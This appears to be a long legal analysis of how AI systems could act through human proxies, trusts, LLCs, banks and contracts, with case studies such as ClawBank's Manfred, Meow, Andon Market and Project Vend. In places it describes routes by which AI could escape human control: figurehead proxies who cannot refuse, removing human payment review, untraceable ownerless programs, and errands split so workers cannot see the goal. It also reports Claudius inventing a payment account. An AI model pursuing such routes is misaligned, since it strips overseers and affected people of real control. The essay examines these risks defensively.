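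A compliant trustee weakens the protection further, especially if the deed names a trust director. In Delaware, even gross negligence or recklessness is not willful misconduct. According to the Colorado Bar Association (2018), willful misconduct requires malice or conduct designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage. Passing on an AI's relayed instructions without reading them would probably not meet that definition. In *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, Erskine (2026) sees a growing governance risk as family businesses adopt AI while trust law changes. An article in Family Wealth Report warns that human review becomes a "legal fiction" when an AI works too fast for anyone to check it, and that this is dangerous if the trust has removed the penalty for failing to supervise.

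A founder could also give an ally the power to replace any trustee who refuses an instruction. The directed-trust act does not apply to that power, so the ally would not have a trust director's duties under the act. The enforcer may be an ally too, since Cayman's special-trust rules do not require the enforcer to be independent of the founder. Even an independent enforcer may learn little about why the trustees acted, because English trustees do not generally have to give reasons for discretionary decisions.

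Murphy describes a more direct way around the trustee's judgment, in which the trustee is an LLC whose human manager must follow the AI. Murphy presents the manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors, but the safeguard is weak because the manager must obey the AI. The LLC would still owe a trustee's duties, though suing it would achieve little if it had no money of its own. The structure may also fail in states that allow only licensed companies to act as trustees.

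A bank officer should therefore check the deed to see who can dismiss the trustee, who the enforcer is and which losses the trustee does not have to cover. The officer should also ask whether the trustee has ever refused one of the AI's instructions and, if so, what happened next.

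## Judging people who act for an AI

A trustee can hold property for an AI's benefit because the trustee is a legal person. Any adult is also a legal person, so an AI can do a good deal through one without a trust or a company. If a program needs a server room, someone can sign the lease in their own name, pay the rent and install whatever the program specifies. The landlord has an ordinary human tenant, and no one files anything with a registrar.

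Acting through a human proxy works today for almost anything one person may lawfully do. It works only as long as that person keeps cooperating, so their reasons for cooperating matter.

### Four kinds of human proxy

A human proxy is a person who signs, owns, manages or speaks as an AI directs.

| Kind of proxy | Why they follow the AI | What would make them stop |
|---|---|---|
| Paid nominee | A fee for lending their name to a post or a shareholding | A personal risk larger than the fee |
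| Employee or contractor | Wages, or payment for a task | Unpaid work, or an order that is plainly unlawful |
| Believer | A conviction that the AI deserves a voice | Losing that conviction |
| Deceived person | They think a human is in charge, or don't know what the task is for | Learning the truth |

One person can fit two rows, such as a courier who thinks the client is a small family firm and is therefore both a contractor and a deceived person. LoPucki's view that nearly anyone would at some point refuse to go further is fairly convincing for nominees and employees, but it fails for deceived people because they never learn that they have reached that point.

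Some people will also pretend to be proxies for an AI. Chesterman warns that if AI systems became legal persons, humans could hide behind "synthetic fronts". Fraudsters can already try a similar excuse by blaming software for their own schemes. California bars one version of this excuse under a state law in force since January 2026, which prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

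### Why the proxy usually becomes the party to the contract

Agency law governs people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes its definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. Under that definition, two people, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

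One article on software that works for people argues that the software cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because it cannot consent to the relationship. The legal definition of agency creates the same difficulty when a person works for software, because the principal must also consent and must also be a person. A company can therefore be a principal, but an AI cannot.

Who is bound by the server-room lease then depends on what the landlord knows. If the signatory has authority from a principal and names that principal, the lease is between the landlord and the principal. If the landlord doesn't know who the principal is, or doesn't know that there is one, the signatory is bound as well. Desai and Riedl explain that a landlord in either position cannot judge whether the principal will pay, so the law lets the landlord rely on the signatory.

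That reasoning is stronger when there is no principal at all. Under the Restatement, someone who knowingly signs for a principal that does not exist, or that lacks the capacity to contract, becomes a party to the contract unless the other side agrees otherwise. Telling the landlord "I'm signing for an AI" therefore protects the proxy less than they might expect, because it does not make the AI liable for the rent.

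Often, though, whoever deployed the AI is a principal the proxy has not thought about. Desai and Riedl show why this matters with an example. A boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and says nothing about how. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. A reasonable person could have understood the instruction that way, so the assistant probably had implied authority, and the boss must repay the $150. The result should be the same if the boss had put an AI in charge of deliveries and the AI gave the order. If the order came from an AI acting for nobody, the assistant would have no one to repay the $150 or cover the legal costs if the delivery led to a lawsuit.

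The proxy also does not have an agent's duties, such as acting with loyalty and care towards the principal and keeping the principal's property separate from their own. An AI with no legal person behind it cannot sue a proxy who pockets the rent money, although whoever supplied the money might be able to. This is a serious weakness of using a lone proxy, and one reason a founder might still want a company or a trust.

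*Principals* (D'Souza, 2026), an essay published by the AI company Boardy, proposes filling the gap by making AI systems principals that answer for what they do. D'Souza complains that AI has produced billions of agents "and not one principal". An AI with its own money could in theory compensate the people it harmed. But Desai and Riedl point out that penalties restrain human agents because humans care about losing money or going to prison, and software is not aware of a penalty in that way. An AI principal might pay for the damage without becoming more careful.

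### When a promise to obey an AI is binding

A promise made only to an AI has no legal force, because nobody can enforce it. A person who vows to do whatever a chatbot asks is legally free to change their mind.

A promise to a person or a company can be binding even if an AI's output determines what the promise requires, as in Bayern's operating agreements. A contractor who agrees with a shop's owner to stock whatever the shop's program orders has made an ordinary contract. Likewise, an employee must follow lawful instructions that the employer sends through software.

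A proxy's promise to act for an AI is only partly enforceable. Courts will not enforce a promise to commit a crime, and directors and trustees cannot promise to give up the judgment their posts require. Agency rests on consent, so either side can generally end it, though doing so may breach a contract. Courts also seldom force anyone to perform personal services, so a proxy who refuses to sign a document for the AI may have to pay damages but will usually not be ordered to sign.

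Whether a court would enforce those damages depends partly on their size. Suppose a nominee earns $500 a month and has agreed to pay $50,000 for any refusal. If refusing to sign one document would cost the other side very little, a judge would probably treat the $50,000 as a penalty and decline to enforce it. But a nominee who cannot afford a lawyer may never find this out. An assessor should therefore count such a clause as evidence that the nominee cannot refuse in practice, whether or not the clause is valid.

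### Nominee owners and directors

A nominee shareholder holds shares for someone else, and a nominee director sits on a board on someone else's behalf. Both arrangements can be lawful, and many businesses use them for ordinary reasons.

A nominee shareholder normally holds shares in trust for the beneficial owner, but software cannot be the beneficiary of a trust. If the nominee is acting for an AI, the shares therefore probably belong either to whoever paid for them or to the nominee outright. This is an inference from general trust law, since no court is known to have decided the point. If it is right, it would always be wrong to tell a bank that the AI owns the company. A nominee who believes she has only lent her name may own the company herself and owe any tax due on its dividends.

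Nominee directors owe the same duties as other directors, and people who avoid the title may still owe such duties. Blycha and colleagues note that in Australia an "officer" includes anyone who takes part in a corporation's decision-making or can significantly affect its financial standing. Someone who carries out an AI's larger decisions for a company could fit that description without joining the board.

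*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes an identity system that would keep an entity dormant if the chain of nominees controlling it does not end in a human being or an accountable fiduciary. This would apply whether the chain consists of shell companies or machines. Software that can act beyond a scope fixed in advance would also need a human with live control, or at least a live means of recovering it.

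A paid nominee could easily satisfy the requirement that the chain end in a human. The nominee would find it harder to fake live control if an inspector tested it, for example by watching the nominee try to pause the software on request.

### People hired through RentAHuman

AI systems already hire people for small jobs. RentAHuman is an online marketplace where an AI agent can search for workers by skill, location and price, post a task and pay for it. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, the software engineer Alex Liteplo built it in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026.

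The platform's large sign-up figures are self-reported and are weak evidence of how much work people do. Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered humans in its early days, when researchers could find 83 visible profiles. A $40 errand to collect a parcel drew 30 applicants but remained undone. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who had registered as a worker. The company's profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor, describes live projects that include an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics firms.

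The tasks JURIST lists are modest: checking that a shop exists, holding up a sign for a photograph, and finding a tree that needs water and watering it. The AI chooses the worker and releases the payment, but a company or developer has usually decided to connect the agent to the platform, and the worker decides whether to take the job.

A worker who waters the tree and isn't paid has to find a legal person to pursue. JURIST suggests the agent's developer, the company whose account the agent used, or RentAHuman itself. Agency law points most naturally to the account's owner, at least if hiring someone was a reasonable way to do the job the owner had set. The worker may have trouble finding out who the owner is.

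The worker might also be an employee. JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the more the arrangement looks like employment. Courts have not settled this even for Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that they were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. Someone who waters one tree has a much weaker claim to be an employee than a full-time driver. But anyone who counts as an employee, including staff at an AI-managed shop such as Andon Market, must be employed by a human or a company.

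RentAHuman workers can refuse a job, but one errand drew 30 applicants, so a refusal may only pass the job to somebody else. Workers may also not know that they have reason to refuse. JURIST warns that an agent could divide the surveillance of a person into errands that each look harmless, so that no worker understands what they are helping with. Criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The workers would probably have none of these, and whoever gave the agent a broad goal might say that they never foresaw the errands. That defence would be weak if the goal was to track the person.

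### Groups that campaign for AI systems

Believers have so far been more visible campaigning for AIs than signing on their behalf. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the entrepreneur Michael Samadi started a nonprofit, the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR), in December 2024 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Stanford's CodeX TechIndex directory, in its entry *United Foundation for AI Rights*, lists the group as active and based in Houston. Three humans and seven AIs lead it.

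Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* repeats UFAIR's own account that it formed at the AIs' behest. *Can AIs suffer?* more cautiously traces the group to several sessions in which a chatbot "appeared to encourage its creation". Chatbots often encourage whatever their users are enthusiastic about, so this is weak evidence that the idea was the AI's. Samadi and the other humans decided to found the organisation, and they would be legally answerable if it broke a contract. In October 2025 UFAIR called on companies and legislators to stop the deletion of AI systems that had taken part in public research, testimony or cultural work.

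Other campaigns have been looser. In early 2026, users protested under the slogan "Save 4o" when OpenAI replaced that model, and more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Both examples come from Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood. Brakel also cites a June 2026 poll of American voters in which 77% wanted AI to always remain a tool under human control and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

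Campaigning for an AI does not make someone its agent, just as a charity that campaigns for whales acts in its own name and needs no authority from them. Agency law becomes relevant only when a campaigner claims to commit the AI to something or holds money that supposedly belongs to it. Asking a court for permission to sue for the AI as its "next friend" raises separate questions. An assessor should not treat membership of a group that campaigns for an AI as a sign of impropriety, though it is relevant to how an unpaid proxy would respond to an instruction that harmed other people.

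### Yampolskiy's argument about figureheads

The proxies described so far lend an AI their private legal capacities, but Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, worries about proxies who hold public office. The argument starts from Bayern's and LoPucki's claim that software can control a company. Such a company never dies, so it can invest for a very long time. A million dollars would become $1.6 trillion in 150 years, which implies a return of about 10% a year. The company could use its wealth to back politicians who could help put human figureheads on the US Supreme Court, and those judges could extend the rights of corporations or create special rights for AIs.

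Each step is possible, but some are weaker than they look. The *Citizens United* decision let companies spend independently on political speech but kept the federal ban on giving directly to candidates, so it did not allow unrestricted corporate donations to politicians, as Yampolskiy assumes. A Supreme Court justice is also a poor figurehead, because a patron cannot remove someone appointed for life. The argument works better for officials who need money for every election. It also does not depend on 150 years of compound interest, since an AI could run a company that is already rich.

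Yampolskiy also imagines AIs directing human bodies through brain implants, which would turn people into "meat avatars". No such technology exists, but the scenario is the extreme case, in which the proxy physically cannot refuse.

### Taking money to be the accountable human

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) want natural persons to control AI systems. According to Markovic, they would not let any company form or operate without an accountable human behind it, but they admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to serve as that human.

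If the law requires only that a company run by software have an accountable human, the post will tend to attract the people with the least to lose. Suppose that such a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2,000,000 judgment against that person. Someone rich enough to pay would lose an average of $20,000 a year and would want a larger fee than that, or a close watch on the software. Someone whose whole wealth is $5,000 can lose no more than that, so the average loss is $50 a year, and they might accept the post for a few hundred dollars. The threat of prison reduces this difference, because a poor nominee fears it as much as a rich one, but a prosecutor would usually have to prove what the nominee knew.

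Having a real person in the post is still useful, partly because, as LoPucki points out, friends and colleagues can shame a human controller even for legal conduct. A person with a business to protect may also behave better than the law requires. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who used AI tools to write advertisements and answer customers. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing it to prevent further mistakes. He could do this because he had the money to absorb the losses and the power to change the software.

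Personal liability pushes nominees in the same direction. Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). Unlimited liability deters only people with assets, so it would work much better if the law also required a minimum level of wealth or insurance.

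### Facts that show whether a proxy can refuse

A job title shows very little about a proxy's power to refuse. The following facts are more useful, and a bank or a court can ask for evidence of most of them.

- **Knowledge.** The proxy knows that the instructions come from an AI, who deployed it and what the task is for.
- **Time.** Instructions reach the proxy before they take effect, in numbers that one person can read. Somebody who approves 400 payments an hour is not reviewing them.
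- **Means.** The proxy has the passwords or keys needed to stop the software and has used them at least once, if only in a test.
- **Cost of refusing.** The proxy would not lose their main income or face a large contractual payment for saying no.
- **Replacement.** A refusal blocks the decision. It counts for little if the AI or an ally can appoint someone more obliging the same afternoon.
- **Something to lose.** The proxy has assets, insurance or a professional licence at stake, and no one has promised to cover every loss.
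- **Other posts.** A person who is the accountable human for 300 companies cannot be paying attention to all of them.
- **Past refusals.** The proxy can describe an instruction they turned down and what happened next. A new company may have no example yet, but several years without one would be a bad sign.

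## Bank accounts, contracts and property

A human proxy can rent a server room for an AI without telling anyone who is really in charge. A company run by an AI must get past more gatekeepers, several of which require a named human. An American LLC usually meets them in roughly this order.

| Step | Gatekeeper | What it checks | Which human it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | State filing office | That the form is complete | Possibly none, since the organiser can be a company |
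| Tax number | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | The name and taxpayer number of a responsible party | Someone who really controls the company |
| Bank account | The bank, or a technology firm working with it | Company papers and proof of identity | The large owners and one person in control |
| Contracts | The other party | Usually only whether it will get paid | None |
| Staff | Tax and labour authorities | Payroll tax, wages and the right to work | Someone to inspect a new worker's documents |
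| Assets | A title company for land, nobody for crypto-assets | Authority to sign | A signatory for land, none for crypto-assets |

### The filing office and the tax number

The filing office checks the least. In Ohio, *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) of the Ohio Revised Code requires "one or more persons" to sign an LLC's articles of organisation. The Ohio Revised Code (2021) defines persons to include individuals, companies and trusts, but does not mention software. The agent who receives court papers for the LLC must also sign an acceptance of that role, but the articles need not name the LLC's members.

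The company then needs an employer identification number (EIN), which banks ask for and which identifies the company for tax purposes. According to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, the applicant must name a responsible party, who "must be a person, not an entity" unless the applicant is a government body. Under the definition quoted in Manatt's *IRS Urges Entities with EINs to Update Responsible Party and Contact Information*, this person must have enough control over the company's money, or enough of a claim to it, to direct in practice where it goes. A nominee does not qualify, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*, and an individual who can bind the company must sign the application even if someone else files it online.

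An applicant therefore cannot answer truthfully for a zero-member LLC or for a company whose only human is a figurehead. But online applicants can receive the number within minutes, so the IRS can hardly have investigated who controls the company.

### Who formed Manfred's company

In May 2026 an AI agent called Manfred was said to have registered a company, obtained a tax number and opened a bank account by itself. Its maker, ClawBank, builds financial tools for AI agents. According to JBizNews, ClawBank announced on X on 1 May that Manfred had formed a company without any direct instruction, and cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC. The news site CoinDesk interviewed the developer, Justice Conder, and many later accounts draw on its article, including TodayOnChain's summary, *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*.

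*ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) quotes an emailed statement from Conder that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first time an AI agent had autonomously "initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation". ClawBank also said that Manfred had an EIN, a crypto wallet and a federally insured bank account. The insurance protects a depositor if the bank fails, but it doesn't show that anyone approved of the depositor. Manfred's X account made a bolder claim, quoted in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* (da Costa, 2026): "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent."

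The accounts disagree about who signed. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells blockchain services, says no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) says a human has to co-sign the first filing, and Rentier Digital, another blog, says Conder filled in a form. None reproduces the filing. Ohio requires the signer to be a person, which can mean a human or a company, and a human would ordinarily have acted for a company. Conder and Conder's firm, Fraction Software LLC of Kent, Ohio, are the obvious candidates, but that is a guess.

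Nobody has publicly identified the member either. Claw Times writes that the LLC belongs to the agent itself, which is legally wrong because software cannot own a share of a company. None of these accounts describes a founder joining and then withdrawing, as Bayern's procedure requires. ClawBank, as quoted by BlockEden.xyz, says the company works within existing US rules, "with ownership and tax rules still applying where required". That would fit an ordinary LLC with one human or corporate owner.

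BlockEden.xyz argues that either ClawBank named a human as the responsible party, in which case Manfred is not officially in control, or the tax form was inaccurate. The first possibility is more likely and could be lawful, because an owner who can switch the agent off and take the money back seems to meet the IRS definition of a responsible party.

The bank account raises another doubt. According to JBizNews, Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before the company was registered. If so, that first account must have belonged to somebody else.

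It is plausible that Manfred filled in and submitted forms through ClawBank's software with little or no prompting, but this clerical work does not make the agent an owner. On this evidence, the company should be classed with those that a human supervises. An assessor could order the articles from Ohio to see who signed them, but would have to ask ClawBank for the tax application and the operating agreement.

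### Who passes the identity check at Meow

Unlike the IRS, a bank must verify identities. Under the federal rule on customer due diligence, it must generally identify each individual who owns 25% or more of a company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A zero-member LLC has no owners to identify, but the bank still needs to identify someone who runs it.

Meow, a financial technology company that works through partner banks, sells a service in which an AI agent does most of the paperwork. It introduced banking for agents in April 2026 and added company formation on 28 May. Meow's chief executive, Brandon Arvanaghi (2026), writes in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent can now form an LLC or corporation in any US state, open the company's account, obtain a card and send a first invoice in one conversation.

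*Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes the identity check as "the one step that requires a human". The human beneficial owner completes it directly with a separate verification company, and the AI's supplier never receives the documents. Earlier publicity had suggested that the human was not needed. *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) listed identity checks among the jobs an agent could complete for a customer, and the Miami Herald's *Meow now lets AI agents open a business account and move money* (2026) repeated this.

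By default, Meow's agents can read the account and prepare payments, but a human must approve each payment before it is sent. The customer can remove that requirement, which changes the human's role, in the terms used earlier, from deciding to supervising. The customer can still cut off the agent's access at any time.

Meow's servers enforce these limits, so a fraudster who tricks the agent still cannot make it exceed them. Desai and Riedl have this sort of design in mind when they argue that the usual separation between a program and the server it depends on can address some worries about AI agents better than legal discipline addresses them for human agents.

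Bryce Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, recommends that anyone running several agents put each in its own LLC under one parent company. An agent that went wrong could then empty only one account, and an injured customer could ordinarily reach only one LLC's assets. This protects the operator, but a customer with a $40,000 claim against an LLC that holds $2,000 might recover only $2,000 unless a court is willing to pierce the veil.

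These claims come from Meow, which is selling the product. If they are accurate, forming a company for an agent takes about fifteen minutes, and one person could own thirty such companies by the end of the week, though the bank would have the same verified human on record for all of them.

### Why a contract made by software binds the company

Once the company has an account, it can trade, and sellers seldom care whether a person or an AI placed the order. In Project Deal, a small trial marketplace run by Anthropic, AI agents made 186 deals for 69 employees, worth more than $4,000 in total, according to BlockEden.xyz.

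American law allows such deals without human review. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. An electronic agent is a tool that acts without human review, and it has none of the duties of a human agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

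That condition explains why an AI's contracts bind the company that deploys it. The company is a legal person that chose to use the program, so the program's order is the company's order. The condition also means that neither act supports a contract made by software that acts for no person.

Under the uniform act, a human who mistypes an order can usually undo the deal if the program offered no chance to correct the error. They must act promptly and give back what they received. A company whose own AI makes the mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less generous.

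The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. The parties can agree on how to decide whose act a system's output is. If they have not, the output counts as the act of whoever uses the system to produce such output. The other party cannot always rely on that output, however. For example, when a café's AI agrees to pay $9,000 for a $90 box of napkins, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the café could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the café did not expect it.

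### Whose knowledge counts

Singapore's highest court decided a dispute of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault in Quoine's systems left the market with almost no ordinary offers, the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. The buyers were other customers whose positions Quoine's software was automatically closing. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

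Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. That defence depends on what the other side knew, and no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, so it could only do what its programmer had set it to do. The majority therefore asked what the programmer knew or had in mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had included the extreme price as a precaution in case market data ran short, and had not been planning to exploit anyone's mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

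The majority's test is hard to apply to a company run by a current AI model. Such a model can respond differently to the same request, and the engineers who trained it know nothing about the café or its napkin orders. A court could instead ask what the people who deployed the agent knew, but they may know nothing about individual orders either. It could also look at the agent's own records. If a supplier's agent had noted that the café's price "must be a typo" and accepted anyway, a judge might well treat the note as evidence of what the supplier knew. Mance's approach would be simpler, since the court would only have to decide what a reasonable human would have noticed.

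### Luna's shop and its staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, opened a small shop in the city called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge of it and its human employees. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

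A Komando.com podcast, *World's first AI store manager*, says Luna had a $100,000 budget and signed the lease. Some person or company must have taken on the lease, even if Luna negotiated it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where the company signed the lease itself and then handed the business to an agent called Mona.

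A person or company must likewise employ Luna's staff and owe their wages and payroll tax. American employers must also have someone examine each new worker's documents and sign a form about the worker's right to work.

News outlets reported in August 2026 that Luna, an AI store manager, had fired an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) treats the dismissal as Luna's decision. But *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. The decision was the reviewers' if they were willing to overrule Luna, but the dismissal is little evidence of whether they were, because so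 many late arrivals made it an easy case.

The shop has done badly as a business. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate report from September that found no customers, nothing useful on sale and heavy losses. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. The café in Stockholm seems to have started better, although PYMNTS was writing only two weeks after it opened, when curiosity alone might have brought in customers. Neither business has a matching human-run business to compare it with, and both are backed by a start-up.

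### Project Vend

Anthropic has published more detail about Project Vend, a series of small shops that it set up with Andon Labs. For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. According to Anthropic's June 2025 report, Claudius lost money, ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, gave discounts to people who asked, and directed customers to a payment account it had made up.

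In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius got newer models, better tools for tracking costs and an AI chief executive to supervise it. The project also expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to routine procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The AI chief executive helped less because it granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

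Some of the remaining mistakes were legal. Claudius was ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures. It also offered a person work as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Outsiders caused the system more trouble than Anthropic's staff did. According to Slashdot, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a similar vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

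AI models have improved greatly since these trials, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current model would trade. The trials are more useful for showing the legal arrangement. Claudius didn't need its own company because Anthropic and Andon Labs held the money and took responsibility for its promises. A supplier who delivered the wrong drinks, or a customer who paid for drinks that never came, could deal with an ordinary business.

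### Holding crypto-assets with only a key

Anyone selling land to an AI-run LLC will probably deal with a title company, which will want proof that the signatory is authorized to act for the buyer. Crypto-asset transfers have no equivalent check, because a blockchain tests only whether the right key signed the transfer, as it does with a DAO vote. A program can create a key for itself, receive payments and spend them on servers, as Maxwell's storage service was meant to do.

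Bayern observed that banks could work the same way and serve anyone who knew the passcode, because an account has no practical need for a person's name. Banking law requires one, so for now this works only with crypto-assets. Even then, many AI agents that trade crypto-assets use a customer's account. The agent described in The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto* works through the user's main account or a separate sandbox, so there is a human customer from the start.

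Suppose instead that a program has the key to $200,000 in crypto-assets and no person or company owns it or acts for it. It can spend the money, but it has no legal rights to enforce. If a thief copies the key, the program cannot sue to get the money back. If it pays $30,000 for servers that never arrive, it has no contract to rely on. If it leaves coins with an exchange that goes bankrupt, it cannot file a claim. Some issuers of dollar-linked tokens can freeze a balance, and the program would have no right to object. To turn its coins into dollars, it would normally need an exchange that checks its customers' identity.

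The $200,000 may also belong to someone else. A 2025 statute for England, Wales and Northern Ireland confirms that digital assets can be property, but only a legal person can own property. To identify the owner, a court would probably look first at whoever supplied the money or deployed the program. That person might owe tax on the money or lose it to creditors, despite being unable to move it because only the program has the key.

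### Software that nobody owns

A program is a harder case when nobody can identify its owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers stories, signs up subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. It would keep running even if all record of its owner disappeared. Fagan is less concerned about software-run companies with a known origin. He thinks the law probably prohibits companies without human managers and that, if it doesn't, rules such as veil piercing still connect them to their creators.

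Fagan's main worry is tax. Suppose two programs that prepare tax returns each make a profit of $100,000. One belongs to a corporation and pays the 21% federal rate, which leaves $79,000. The other has no traceable owner and pays no tax. It could charge its customers $21,000 less in total and still make as much as its competitor does after tax. Over time, the untaxed program might drive out the taxed one, and people would have a reason to deliberately give up ownership of their software.

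The economist Tyler Cowen raised the related problem of AI agents that create further agents no human asked for, and suggested that nobody owns these. Fagan disagrees and applies accession, the old rule that the owner of a cow also owns its calf. If the new agent can be traced to an existing one, the existing agent's owner also owns the new one and has to account for its income. This seems right, because otherwise an owner could escape responsibility by letting one program write the next. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) summarise a paper in which Gervais and Nay take a compatible view about harm, that a system's autonomy does not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

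In an interview published by Harvard University (2026), Fagan compares AI agents with dogs and wolves. If a Pomeranian bites you, you can sue its owner, but if a wolf does, there is nobody to sue. An untraceable AI is like the wolf, and Fagan proposes giving it an owner through first possession, the rule that lets a finder keep what belongs to nobody. If the AI runs in a shared data centre, it would go to whoever first gained decrypted access and took custody of it. The exception is an AI running on a server that only one person uses, which would belong to that person.

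This rule would reward people for breaking into software. Someone who defeats a program's encryption may be rescuing an abandoned asset or stealing one whose owner values privacy, and unauthorised access to a computer is generally a crime. The law would need a way to establish that a program is ownerless before anyone breaks into it, perhaps through a public notice and a waiting period.

First possession also works least well for the programs that matter most. Plenty of people would claim a profitable newsletter, but nobody would want a program that loses money or harms people, particularly if the new owner became liable for what it did next. Fagan proposes that governments or charities offer a bounty for capturing such programs. The bounty would have to exceed the cost of making the program safe, say $50,000, and somebody would have to notice the program first.

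It is unclear how many unowned programs could keep running for long. A large data-centre company normally records who its customers are and can switch off an account when payments stop, so the program would have to find hosts that accept crypto-assets and don't check who their customers are. The untraceable tax preparer would also need customers willing to pay in crypto-assets and give their financial details to an anonymous business. It could not sue customers who didn't pay, and these problems together could easily cost it more than the $21,000 it saves in tax.

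## Lawsuits, liability and punishment

The untraceable tax preparer cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay, but a company running the same program could. Suppose an LLC owns Maxwell's storage service, software makes all the company's decisions, and a customer owes it $40,000. The debt is ordinary, but the lawsuit raises procedural difficulties because courts expect to deal with a person at several points where this company has none.

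### Capacity and standing to sue

Capacity is the legal ability to be a party to a lawsuit. In US federal courts, a corporation's capacity depends on the law under which it was formed. For an LLC, judges may look instead to the law of the state where the court sits. An LLC has capacity either way, because state LLC statutes let these companies sue and be sued in their own names.

Software cannot sue in its own name. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes, the law distinguishes sharply between persons and objects, and it treats AI systems as objects. If someone filed a complaint in an AI system's name, a judge would dismiss it or ask which person was really suing.

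A claimant also needs standing to sue, which in federal court means an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The unpaid $40,000 is the LLC's loss, so the LLC's owner, if it has one, usually cannot sue for the money. The program has lost nothing in law either, even if it stops running because the unpaid bill left no money for its servers. It decides whether the LLC sues, but has neither the capacity nor the standing to sue for itself.

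### Suing as an animal's next friend

Someone who wanted to sue on behalf of the program without going through a company might try to act as its next friend. This is a person who brings a case for somebody who cannot bring it alone, usually a child or an adult without the mental capacity to sue.

People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued for copyright infringement on behalf of a monkey in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), which Justia summarises. Naruto, a crested macaque, had taken several pictures of himself with a wildlife photographer's unattended camera, and the photographer published them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that Naruto had standing under the Constitution because the complaint described him as the author and owner of the photographs and alleged economic harm. It still dismissed the case because, as the Animal Legal & Historical Center explains,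 the Copyright Act does not expressly allow animals to sue.

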